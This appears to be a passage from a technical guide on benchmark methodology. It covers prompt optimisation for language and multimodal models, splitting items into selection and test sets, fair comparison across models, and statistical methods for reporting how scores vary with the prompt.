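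The optimiser appeared to succeed on all three tasks if judged only by its own scores. With 256 selection items, the gain in those scores differed from the real gain by at most 3 points. However, GEPA didn't find better prompts with the larger set, probably in part because scoring each candidate on more items left it fewer candidates to try. Another optimiser, MIPROv2, did benefit on TREC, where its real gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

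Choosing a prompt by its score on the test set does not help. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines 12 searches for prompts that detect toxic text in several languages. The candidate that scored best on the test data seemed to beat the optimiser's choice by 0.021 on an accuracy measure for the group of texts that each prompt handled worst. But when the researchers picked the best candidate on one half of the test items and scored it on the other half, it did 0.001 worse than the optimiser's choice.

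Before using the test set, an evaluator can also check whether a gain is larger than luck would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) gives two examples, each with 100 selection items. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, GEPA tried nine candidates and gained 1.3 points. The best of nine candidates would typically gain 2.6 points by luck alone, so there was little reason to think the prompt had improved. On the mathematics set MATH-500, GEPA tried three candidates and gained 6.0 points, which luck would rarely produce, and most of that gain remained on the test set.

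### How many items to put in each set

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the reported items "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends dividing the data into three sets with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying prompts by hand and reading the replies
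- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, which serves as the selection set
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which nobody looks at until tuning is over

The evaluator first uses the exploratory items to see how the model behaves and whether its results roughly match published ones. A large mismatch may mean that the provider is serving a degraded version. The evaluator then tunes the setup by hand or with an optimiser, which can clarify ambiguous instructions, adapt the format to the model or change the reasoning effort. The evaluator records the settings they discarded as well as those they kept. The Network warns that too little elicitation hides what a model can do, while too much can overfit to the tuning items.

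The percentages are only a starting point, and the Network notes that the absolute number of items matters more. For comparing models, the larger share should often go to the test set instead. On a 200-item benchmark, the percentages leave 40 to 60 items for the test, which gives a standard error of 6 to 8 percentage points at 60% accuracy. A test set of 600 items would require a benchmark of 2,000 to 3,000. It seems better to set aside enough test items first and tune on the rest. A large tuning share is easier to justify when estimating the upper limit of a risky capability, since missing a good prompt may then do more harm than an imprecise score.

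If the benchmark is too small for separate selection and test sets, the evaluator can choose a prompt on one half and score it on the other, then repeat with the halves swapped and average the two scores. This way, the evaluator never scores a prompt on the items used to choose it. The two halves may lead to different prompts, so the average measures the selection procedure rather than a single prompt.

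*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method called SIREN, which takes a frozen shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a fresh pool of items. SIREN gives weight to every prompt on the shortlist. With the weighting used in the main experiments, a prompt that scores 80% gets only 22% more weight than one that scores 60%. The result is therefore close to an average over the shortlist and may be well below the best prompt's score.

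### How TP-Eval searches

*TP-Eval* is the most detailed attempt to build this kind of search into a multimodal benchmark. It involves the model under evaluation and two helpers, an answer analyser and an optimiser, both of them GPT-4o mini. For each task, the search runs as follows:

1. The evaluated model answers about 20 selection items under the current prompt.
2. The answer analyser extracts the chosen options. It also looks at the items the model got wrong, including the images, and writes a brief explanation of what went wrong.
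3. The program gives the prompt a score c, defined below.
4. The optimiser receives the eight best prompts so far, with their scores and explanations, and writes three new ones. It may edit only a limited number of words, and the limit shrinks as the search goes on.
5. After 16 rounds, the program scores all the prompts again with a different weight and keeps the highest.

The score combines accuracy with similarity to the original prompt:

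c = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × similarity

The program measures similarity by converting both prompts into numerical representations with BERT, an older language model, and comparing them. The original prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself. The weight α is 0.8 during the search and 0.6 in the final ranking.

The lower weight makes it harder for a lucky prompt to win. Suppose the original prompt gets 12 of 20 items right, and a rewording with a similarity of 0.90 gets 13:

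| | Original | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| During the search, α = 0.8 | 0.680 | 0.700 |
| In the final ranking, α = 0.6 | 0.760 | 0.750 |

The rewording wins during the search but loses in the final ranking, where it would need 14 right answers to win. The final ranking is still a weak safeguard, because two extra right answers raise a score by 10 points, which is less than the standard error of 11 points on each score.

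The paper describes the method as using a higher α in the final ranking, but its settings use a lower one, and its results support the lower value. Keeping α at 0.8 caused overfitting, and values between 0.5 and 0.6 worked best. The accuracies in that comparison are close to the final benchmark scores, so the researchers seem to have compared the values on test items. If they did, they chose a setting partly on the test set. This probably inflated the scores only slightly, because all the tasks share one value of α, but the researchers should have made the comparison on the selection set.

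### What the search gained and lost

The researchers ran the search on 83 tasks from MMT-Bench.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | DeepSeek-VL-7B | Mini-InternVL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the original prompts | 50.4 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| Score with tuned prompts | 54.4 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| Tasks that improved | 32 | 21 | 16 |
| Average relative gain on those tasks | 25.1% | 23.3% | 40.4% |

The 25.1% gain for LLaVA is a relative gain and covers only the 32 tasks on which LLaVA improved. Over all 83 tasks, the score rose by 4.0 points, or 7.9% of its original value. Averaging only the tasks whose scores rose would give a positive number even if the new prompts were no better than the old ones.

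The overall gains are more credible because each prompt was chosen using about 20 items that were separate from the test items. Some of the gains come from correcting an odd response pattern. When asked whether there were any similarities between two pictures in MMT-Bench, LLaVA answered yes to all 180 items and scored 23%. With a tuned prompt, it scored 52%.

LLaVA also lost about 6% on six tasks. The researchers attribute this to the small selection sets, and the calculation above supports that explanation. A search that picks among dozens of prompts using only 20 items will sometimes pick a worse one. Testing on separate data can detect the resulting loss but can't prevent it.

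The conference version of *TP-Eval* also gives figures for moving prompts between models. Each cell shows the change in points from the original prompts.

| Tested model | LLaVA's prompts | DeepSeek's prompts | InternVL's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | +3.97 | +0.78 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek | +0.87 | +2.10 | −0.04 |
| InternVL | +2.12 | +1.06 | +2.29 |

Every model did best with its own prompts, which supports tuning prompts for each model. But the two losses were negligible, and InternVL gained almost as much from LLaVA's prompts as from its own, so many of LLaVA's prompts must simply have been clearer.

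But using one model's tuned prompts for every model can change which one scores higher. With LLaVA's prompts, InternVL would score 56.7 and DeepSeek 56.1, whereas DeepSeek leads with the original prompts and when each model uses its own tuned prompts. The gaps are all below one point, so these results don't show which model is better.

### The prompt that learned the option order

*TP-Eval* reports a failure that a held-out test would not detect. The task was to judge whether the behaviour in a picture was normal. When the researchers removed the written explanations from the prompt search, the optimiser produced a prompt stating that option A meant normal and option B meant abnormal. This was wrong for some items because the benchmark had randomised the order of the options. Accuracy was still higher than with the full method, and the researchers call the result misleading.

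The most likely explanation is that A happened to mean "normal" more often than not in both the selection and test items. Splitting the data protects against luck specific to the selection set, but not against a shortcut that also works on the test set.

Two checks would catch this case. The evaluator can read the frozen prompt for anything about letters, positions or common answers, and can rotate the options and run the same prompt again. If accuracy drops after the rotation, the prompt's score depended on the original order. The evaluator should publish the rotated result beside the first and not use it to choose another prompt.

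### DSPy with HELM

The most complete study of tuned prompts inside an established benchmark suite used only text. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) combined HELM, a suite that usually gives every model the same fixed prompt, with DSPy, a framework that builds and optimises prompts. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B on seven benchmarks of general reasoning and medicine.

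The optimisers drew worked examples from training items, compared candidate prompts on validation items and never had access to HELM's test items. Accuracy rose by an average of 6 percentage points with each model's best prompting method, and the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

Most of the gain came from one instruction. These are the averages over all models and benchmarks:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
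|---|---|
| HELM's own, answer only | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in DSPy's layout | 61.4% |
| With a request for step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| With reasoning, plus optimised examples or instructions | 66.3% |

HELM's prompt gave the models no room to write out their reasoning before answering, and five of the six didn't reason by default. Asking for reasoning fixed this and left little for an optimiser to add. The sixth model, o3-mini, already reasoned before its visible reply, and scored 73.2% without the request and 72.7% with it. Aali and colleagues also tested the request on a set of medical calculations, changing nothing else in the prompt. It raised Qwen3 4B's score from 8.7% to 21.7% and GPT-4o's from 19.9% to 26.8%.

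Prompt search is therefore likely to produce smaller gains on current models that reason by default. For models that don't, a shared prompt that allows reasoning may provide most of the benefit without any search.

Even this careful design used the test scores to make one choice, since the 6-point average takes whichever method scored highest on the test for each model. This has little effect on the average, because the optimised prompts gained 5.8 points without any such choice, but it matters more for close rankings. On the medical calculations, o3-mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% under HELM's prompt, but they scored 34.7% and 35.3% when each had its best method. The 95% intervals are about 3 points either way, so the second result is a tie. Other changes are clearer, such as on GSM8K, where GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than 6 ahead.

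The study may also include a case of poor selection. On MMLU-Pro, the optimisers had only 35 validation items, which gives a standard error of about 8 points. MIPROv2 chose a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B that scored 56.5% on the test, compared with 64.7% for HELM's prompt and 68.5% for the plain request to reason.

### The nearest multimodal equivalent

No multimodal study from 2026 quite matches that design. The closest, *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compared prompt optimisers on four small multimodal models. It used 150 training items, 150 selection items and a full test set from each benchmark. All the searches started from the same prompts, ran for 20 steps and used Qwen3.5-9B to write new prompts. The study repeated each search three times.

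The CMVF study found that an optimiser did better when it could see the images that the evaluated model got wrong. The study's method had the best average for all four models. The results are also useful for comparing models. The table gives average test accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Optimiser | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 53.4% | 54.4% | −1.0 |
| DSPy | 56.1% | 55.4% | +0.7 |
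| CMVF | 60.1% | 58.7% | +1.4 |
| ProTeGi | 57.1% | 55.6% | +1.5 |
| REVOLVE | 58.2% | 54.7% | +3.5 |
| TextGrad | 58.6% | 54.5% | +4.1 |

In every row, the two models had the same data, number of steps and optimiser, yet the lead ranges from −1.0 to 4.1 points. Treating the models equally removes favouritism, but the lead still depends on which search was used.

A single search can also produce prompts that perform very poorly. On ChartQA, OPRO's prompts for Qwen3.5-4B averaged 25.1% over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 28.4 points, while every other optimiser averaged at least 75%. An evaluator who ran OPRO only once might have reached very different conclusions about the model's ability to read charts, depending on the run. Aali and colleagues ran each search only once, so their intervals don't include this variation.

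The main results compare the optimisers with one another, not with the starting prompt, so they don't show how much tuning changed the models' ranking. They do add to the previous section's evidence from medical images that prompts from a good search can transfer between models. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 71.5% to 73.1% with prompts that CMVF had tuned for the other three models. It averaged 70.3% with prompts that TextGrad tuned for it directly, and 75.0% with prompts that CMVF tuned for it.

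### What equal treatment requires

A fair comparison first requires the same search budget for every model, meaning the same number of candidate prompts and the same selection items. Matching only the total number of replies isn't enough. With 960 replies, an evaluator can score 48 candidates on 20 items or 6 candidates on 160 items, and the first search will find more prompts that score well by chance.

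Putting more effort into choosing prompts for some models than for others can decide how they rank. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. Choosing prompts selectively could put any of the six first, including models that came last with the default prompts.

An even stricter method gives every model the same candidate prompts. The evaluator runs a search on each model, pools all the prompts and lets each model keep the one that works best for it on the selection set. If three models contribute 16 new prompts each, the pool has 49 prompts, including the original. A model then can't lose just because its own search missed a good prompt that a rival's search found. InternVL's gain from LLaVA's prompts suggests that separate searches would miss such prompts fairly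 often.

The optimiser, including the language model that writes the prompts, should also be the same for all the models compared. Ideally, the prompt-writing model comes from a family that isn't in the comparison. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B wrote prompts for two Qwen models and two others, and nobody knows whether that helped the Qwen models. Repeating the search with a second optimiser would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of optimiser.

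Evaluators also need a rule for failed searches. When one of Sadjoli and colleagues' searches produced no new prompt for a model on MMLU, they left that result out. Keeping the model in the table with its original prompt would be fairer, because a user who ran the same search would be left with that prompt.

Neither the evaluator, the optimiser nor a model's developer should have access to the test items before the prompts are frozen. Only private items can fully ensure this. With a public benchmark, the evaluator can keep the test items out of their own prompt search, but the developer may already have tuned on them, and the language model that writes the prompts may have been trained on them.

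Finally, the evaluator should publish every final prompt and the number of candidates it was chosen from. For three models on 83 tasks, that is 249 prompts, which easily fit in a file. Aali and colleagues warn that work like theirs could encourage people to game leaderboards if evaluators don't report search budgets or take similar precautions.

When prompts are published, readers can find problems that scores alone don't reveal. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, Qwen3.5-4B scored 63.8% with a TextGrad prompt that recommended "explicitly ignoring any text" that visual inspection alone couldn't verify. It scored 69.1% with an OPRO prompt that included an instruction to imagine its mind as a still pond. A reader who saw only the two scores might think the OPRO prompt explained the task better.

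## Reporting variation across prompts and deciding whether models differ

Two models run under several frozen prompts will almost never have identical average scores. Before calling one model better, the evaluator has to estimate how much the gap would change with other items, other prompts or another run.

### Three sources of uncertainty

A benchmark contains some of the questions its makers could have asked, and a prompt is one of many ways to ask them. A model may also answer differently when the evaluator sends exactly the same prompt again. For one model's average score over P prompts and N items, with R replies to each combination, these sources add up as follows:

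variance = I/N + V/P + X/(N × P) + E/(N × P × R)

- I is the variance between items, because some are harder than others.
- V is the variance between prompts, because some suit the model better across the whole benchmark.
- X is the variance from particular pairings, such as a wording that confuses the model on one item only.
- E is the variance between repeated replies to the same prompt.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) derives longer versions of this formula that include terms for temperature and the model that judges the replies.

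The number of items appears in every term except V/P. Adding items therefore makes the score more precise for the prompts in use but gives no information about other prompts. The table shows this effect for an invented model with 60% accuracy, where I is 0.15, V is 0.001, X is 0.04, E is 0.05 and R is 1. A V of 0.001 means the model's true scores under different prompts have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

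| Prompts | Items | Replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 4.7 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | The same 200 for each prompt | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | The same 1,000 for each prompt | 5,000 | 1.9 points |

Five prompts on 200 items give the same precision as one prompt on 10,000 items, with a tenth of the replies. An evaluator who used one prompt on 10,000 items and accounted only for item sampling would report a standard error of 0.5 points, about a sixth of the real one.

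In Messing's simulation of this mistake, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000, because they shrank around a score that was off by a constant amount. The simulation was harsher than most benchmarks because it combined the effects of prompt, temperature and judge, which Messing rescaled to similar sizes to make the problem visible.

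Messing ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 on 200 items from MMLU, the text-only exam benchmark, with five versions of the prompt. Wording explained about 0.5% of the variance in single answers, while differences between items explained 43%, pairings of items with models 21%, and repetition 20%. Averaging over 200 items divides those last three shares by 200, leaving about 0.4% in total, but with a single prompt the whole 0.5% from wording remains. Wording can therefore be the largest source of uncertainty in a benchmark score even when it explains little of the variance in single answers. The practical effect here was small, because wording barely affected two of the three models, and simple intervals still contained the right value 93% of the time.

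### Two models under five prompts

In a hypothetical comparison, models A and B answer 1,000 multiple-choice items using prompts that differ only in the instruction after the options.

| Prompt | Instruction | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly. | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| q2 | Reply with the letter of the correct option only. | 58 | 61 | −3 |
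| q3 | Choose the correct option and give only its letter. | 66 | 59 | +7 |
| q4 | Which option is correct? Give only the letter. | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| q5 | Pick the right answer and write only its letter. | 64 | 60 | +4 |
| Mean | | 62 | 60 | +2 |

The five differences have a standard deviation of 3.81 points. With so few values, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.776 from the t distribution instead of the usual 1.96:

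standard error = 3.81 / √5 = 1.70

interval = 2 ± 2.776 × 1.70 = −2.7 to 6.7

Averaged over all suitable prompts, A could plausibly lead B by nearly 7 points or trail it by nearly 3. An evaluator who had run only q3 would have reported a 7-point win for A, which would have looked convincing on 1,000 items. A also has both the highest and the lowest score in the table, so it wins if the evaluator compares best scores (66 to 61) and loses if they compare worst scores (58 to 59).

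Adding prompts would narrow this interval much more than adding items, which would have little effect. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with 17 prompts. The evaluator should choose the number of prompts in advance, because adding prompts until the interval excludes zero would produce false findings much more than 5% of the time.

#### Why the differences are paired

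The calculation first subtracts B's score from A's under each prompt. Suppose two other models score 80, 70 and 75, and 77, 67 and 72, under three prompts. Both models' scores vary by 10 points, but the first model leads by exactly 3 every time. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give the gap a standard error of 4 points and make a steady lead look like noise. Messing's formula for comparing models therefore drops the part of the prompt effect that all models share. It keeps the part that helps one model more than another, which also causes ranking reversals.

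Pairing usually narrows the interval, but here it widens it because A does best under q3 and worst under q2, while B does the reverse. Without pairing, the interval would be about −1.9 to 5.9. The paired interval is still the right one, because both models were scored on the same five prompts and respond to them in opposite ways.

#### What the interval assumes

The interval treats the five prompts as a random sample from a larger set of prompts the evaluator would have accepted. It also assumes that the differences are independent and approximately normally distributed, but five values are too few to check this.

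The sampling assumption is the most likely to fail. If four of the five prompts were light edits of one sentence, the evaluator would effectively have about two prompts, and the interval would be too narrow. Messing had a language model write the rewordings and treats the resulting estimate of prompt variance as a lower bound, since such rewordings may be more alike than prompts written by different researchers. An evaluator who picked the five prompts after seeing the scores could produce almost any interval.

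The simplest remedy is to write a rule for acceptable prompts, collect several dozen that meet it, and draw the test prompts from them at random. The result would apply to prompts that meet the rule. It wouldn't cover prompts that ask for reasoning, for example, because all five here ask for only a letter.

An evaluator may also care only about the prompts tested. A company that will use exactly these five prompts can treat them as fixed. For that company, model A is 2 points better on these items, apart from run-to-run noise.

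#### Adding the uncertainty about items

The interval of −2.7 to 6.7 concerns these 1,000 items. To cover similar items that the benchmark doesn't contain, the evaluator averages each model's marks over the five prompts for every item, subtracts B's average from A's, and takes the standard deviation of the 1,000 results. If that is 0.40:

standard error from items = 0.40 / √1,000 = 1.3 points

combined standard error = √(1.70² + 1.26²) = 2.1 points

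Keeping the cautious multiplier of 2.776 gives an interval of −3.9 to 7.9. The sum also counts a little of the random noise twice, so the true interval is probably somewhat narrower. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the prompts, though most would come from the items if there were 100 of them instead of 1,000.

### What each summary hides

A report can't always print every score, so the evaluator has to choose summaries. The flip rates below cover all five prompts and are also invented.

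| Summary | A | B | What a reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62 | 60 | Whether the score depends on the prompt at all |
| Trimmed mean (without the highest and lowest) | 62 | 60 | Whether the model collapses under an occasional prompt |
| Range | 8 | 2 | Where the scores between the extremes lie |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 0.7 | Whether the scores form one cluster or two |
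| Worst score | 58 | 59 | How often the model does that badly |
| Rank distribution | First on 3, tied on 1, second on 1 | First on 1, tied on 1, second on 3 | Whether the gaps are large or tiny |
| Flip rate | 24% | 27% | Whether the changes made answers better or worse |

The range, like the best and worst scores, depends on how many prompts the evaluator tried. If a model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected range is about 7 points with five prompts, 9 with ten and 13 with fifty, even though the model is equally sensitive in all three cases. The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, so it is better for comparing studies with different numbers of prompts.

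A model's best and worst scores across many prompts are both partly due to luck. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) treats the ranking of prompts as random, because differences between prompts are often small compared with the noise in evaluating them. Evaluators should therefore rerun a prompt on new items before reporting that it is a model's worst.

#### Reading the flip rate with the spread

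B's scores vary much less than A's, yet B changes its answer on slightly more items. The two facts fit together if B's changes are scattered. Suppose B flips on 270 items, and each of those is right under four prompts and wrong under one, or the reverse. If the odd prompt out is random for each item, B's five scores will have a standard deviation of:

√(0.27 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.7 points

(The 0.2 is the variance of five marks when one differs from the other four.) The calculation gives 0.7 points for both models. B's observed spread is also 0.7, so there is no sign that any prompt is generally better or worse for B. A's observed spread is 3.2, so some prompts must be shifting many of A's answers in the same direction. The evaluator could look for the feature of q2 that lowers A's score, but no single change of wording is likely to make B's answers more consistent.

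Even the flip rate misses some instability. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, point out that measures based on accuracy can't distinguish a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. A flip rate does separate those two, but it misses a fall in confidence that leaves the answer unchanged. Their index instead measures how much the probability of a reply changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the original:

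change = |log(probability under the new prompt / probability under the old prompt)| / (tokens in the reply)

The prompt sensitivity index POSIX measures how much the log-probability per token of a model's reply changes when the prompt is swapped for another with the same intent, averaged over all pairs of prompts. If a model answers B with probability 0.9 under one prompt and 0.6 under another, the index is 0.41 even though the answer is the same. Among eight text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, changing the template on MMLU gave values of 0.81 to 1.67, while spelling errors gave 0.07 to 0.53. Evaluators can rarely use the index on proprietary models, because it requires access to these probabilities. It also ignores whether answers are right, so it can only supplement an accuracy score.

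#### Ranks and default prompts

Ranks are easy to read when a study has many models, and they show where reversals happen. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six text models by how often they gave harmful replies, using 12 versions of the judge's prompt. The rankings agreed closely, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89. The safest and least safe models kept their places almost every time, and the reversals were mostly among the four in between, which the average tau alone doesn't show.

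In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen put intervals around the ranks themselves. They resampled their tasks and prompts 1,000 times and ranked the six embedding models again each time. With the standard prompts, the results were:

| Model | Average rank | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 3.0 | 3 to 3 |
| BGE-large | 4.1 | 4 to 5 |
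| BGE-base | 5.4 | 5 to 6 |
| BGE-small | 5.6 | 4 to 6 |

The table supports dividing the models into three groups rather than ranking them from first to sixth. KaLM and Qwen3 are ahead of the rest, but the table doesn't show which of the two is better. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen give the example of BGE-large overtaking E5-large when only BGE-large uses its best prompts, but after resampling, BGE-large's average rank is 3.9, behind E5-large's 3.1.

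Scores typically varied modestly across prompts. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) had a median of 2% to 6%, but it reached 30% to 45% for the BGE models on a few tasks. An average over the tasks would hide those cases. On one search task, Qwen3's scores formed two clusters, and its published score fell in the upper one. A mean and standard deviation would suggest a typical score between the clusters, where there were few scores.

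The study also shows why a report should give the default prompt's score alongside the distribution of scores across prompts. The BGE models used the same default prompt, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:", for every task, including judging the sentiment of tweets, where most other prompts did better. For most of the models, however, the published score was above the median for the tested prompts. If the report states what share of the tested prompts scored below the default, readers can see whether the default understates or overstates typical performance.

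Embedding models don't write replies, so these percentages aren't a guide to multimodal models, but the method of resampling ranks works for any table of scores.

### Separating items, prompts and models

A paired interval is enough for two models with complete data. With many models, missing replies or several kinds of prompt, a generalized linear mixed model can analyse every reply at once. It predicts the chance p that a reply is correct:

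log(p / (1 − p)) = model + item + prompt + (model with item) + (model with prompt)

The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, while p always stays between 0 and 1. The log-odds scale also fits how prompts tend to work, because an easy item leaves less room for a prompt to do harm. An instruction that lowers the log-odds by 0.2 reduces a 62% chance of a correct answer to 57%, but a 95% chance only to 94%.

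"Mixed" refers to two kinds of effect. The model effects are fixed, meaning that the evaluator wants to know about these particular models. The item and prompt effects are random, meaning that the evaluator treats them as draws from larger groups and estimates how much such draws vary. In the R package lme4, the analysis takes one command:

```
glmer(correct ~ model + (1 | item) + (1 | prompt) +
        (1 | item:model) + (1 | prompt:model),
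      family = binomial, data = replies)
```

The important term for deciding whether A beats B is `prompt:model`, which covers prompts that suit one model better than the other, as q3 suits A. Without it, the software would treat the 5,000 replies per model as independent evidence about the gap, even though they come from only five prompts. The linear mixed model in the 48-format study needed different terms because its aim was to estimate the average effects of brackets and labels.

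With only five prompts, a mixed model gives a very rough estimate of how much prompts vary. The software may set that variance to exactly zero, which doesn't prove that prompts have no effect. Messing recommends using at least three prompts, and computing intervals from simulated data when there are only a few. Each source's share of the variance also depends on the scale. In a safety test where 94% of replies were safe, disagreement among judges about particular items explained 44% of the variance on the ordinary scale and 87% on the log-odds scale, though it was the largest source on both.

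Paruchuri and colleagues fitted a related statistical model to results from their reordered multimodal inputs. It estimates a difficulty for each item and an ability for each language model, and separates an order's average effect from its effect on a particular item. Because it has no term for an order's effect on a particular language model, it can show which kinds of input are unstable but not whether a given order favours Gemini over Claude.

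#### NIST AI 800-3

In February 2026 NIST published a report recommending these models for AI evaluation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They distinguish two quantities that a single accuracy figure can stand for:

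- Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark.
- Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

In the example above, the interval for the gap in benchmark accuracy is −2.7 to 6.7, and the interval for generalized accuracy is −3.9 to 7.9. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, based on the spread of scores across items, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. When its assumptions held, the mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals.

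The NIST report doesn't appear to model prompt effects. NIST's summary divides the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question, and doesn't mention prompts. Messing's comparison of frameworks also counts two variance components in the report. The division is still useful for measuring consistency. Some of the models averaged about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but answered individual questions about tables of penguins more consistently than questions about logical fallacies.

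Without a prompt term, a narrower interval only makes the estimate more precise for the prompt the evaluator used. NIST's separate draft on running benchmarks, AI 800-2, warns in a passage that Princeton University quotes that "the analysis procedure may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". An evaluator who already uses the NIST approach can account for prompt variation by running several prompts and adding the two prompt terms from the command above.

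### Testing more prompts on the same budget

Running every prompt on every item is rarely the best use of money. The evaluator can instead divide the 1,000 items at random into five groups of 200 and run each group under a different prompt. Each item then needs only one reply per model. With the variances from the invented model at the start of this section:

variance = 0.15/1,000 + 0.001/5 + (0.04 + 0.05)/1,000 = 0.00044

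standard error = 2.1 points

One prompt on the same 1,000 items also takes 1,000 replies, but has a standard error of 3.5 points. The complete design takes 5,000 replies and lowers the error only to 1.9. For a comparison, A and B should receive the same pairings of items and prompts, and each group should have a similar mix of subjects and difficulty.

The saving leaves the evaluator with less detail. Each prompt's score is based on 200 items and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the range and worst score would mostly reflect noise. The evaluator also can't calculate a flip rate, because no item appears under two prompts. Running every prompt on a random 100 of the items would make this possible, but a flip rate of 25% would have a standard error of more than 4 points.

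A pilot can show how to divide the budget among items, prompts and repeated runs. Messing suggests using 30 items, three prompts and five repeats, or 450 replies, to find the largest source of variance. In the MMLU test, the resulting plan used every available item before adding prompts. Its error was roughly half that of the single-prompt plans, which stopped improving once they had run out of items. Repeated runs of one prompt were the least effective use of the budget.

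#### PromptEval

With a hundred prompts, even a balanced design leaves too few items per prompt to score each one directly. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a method called PromptEval for this case. It works in four steps:

1. Choose which pairs of prompt and item to run. Each new pair uses one of the prompts with the fewest replies so far, and then one of the least-used items that this prompt hasn't yet had.
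2. Fit a model in which each prompt has a strength t and each item a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct reply is 1 / (1 + e^(b − t)).
3. Predict the missing marks, and estimate each prompt's score as s × (accuracy on the items it was run on) + (1 − s) × (average prediction for the rest), where s is the share of items already run.
4. Put the estimated scores in order and read off the median, the lowest 5% or any other point.

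Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the evaluator wants to cover 100 prompts, so a complete run takes 100,000 replies. With 2,000 replies, each prompt gets 20 items and each item gets two prompts. The share s is then 2%, so the estimates depend almost entirely on the statistical model's predictions. These are better than the raw accuracy on 20 items because every reply to an item, under any prompt, helps to estimate how hard that item is. More elaborate versions of PromptEval also use the prompt's text, so that replies under one prompt help to estimate accuracy under similar prompts.

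Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on text benchmarks for which they had complete results:

| Benchmark | Models | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 100 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 11 | 136 to 188 |
| LMentry (simple language tasks) | 16 | 226 to 259 |

PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores across prompts from 200 to 1,600 replies per task. Compared with the true distribution, every version was more accurate overall than simply averaging the observed scores for each prompt. The estimated median was accurate with 200 replies, which on BIG-bench Hard is about 1% of a complete run. Estimates for the best and worst prompts usually needed more replies. On MMLU, the method could estimate various quantiles of the distribution over 100 prompts from as many replies as two ordinary single-prompt runs produce.

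PromptEval is therefore better suited to estimating typical performance than worst cases, which may matter most to an evaluator assessing reliability. The basic version also assumes that a better prompt improves the log-odds of success by the same amount on every item. Sadrieh's results on pairings of phrasings and examples show that this is a simplification, though it affects an average over many items less than a prediction for one. Since the original tests used open text models from 2024 or earlier, an evaluator of multimodal models should first run one model on every combination of prompt and item, then check that PromptEval recovers its scores from a fraction of the replies.

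Averaged over all 57 MMLU subjects, the models' scores varied relatively little with the prompt, and Llama 3 70B came first under every template. Within a single subject, however, most models' scores differed by around 10 points on average between their best and worst prompts. A benchmark's overall ranking can therefore be reliable even when its results by subject are not, so a report that includes results by subject should give the prompt spread for each one.

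### A completed report for the example

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates, inference settings and scoring configuration, and to keep complete logs of inputs and outputs. It also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that researchers write down and approve their experiments before they collect any data. For a comparison across prompts, the most useful things to settle in advance are the prompts, the summary statistic that will decide the result and the smallest difference between models that would matter.

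An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the models are equally good, since A could still be 6 points better. If the evaluator had decided in advance that gaps under 2 points don't matter, the whole interval would have to lie between −2 and 2 to show that the models are practically equal.

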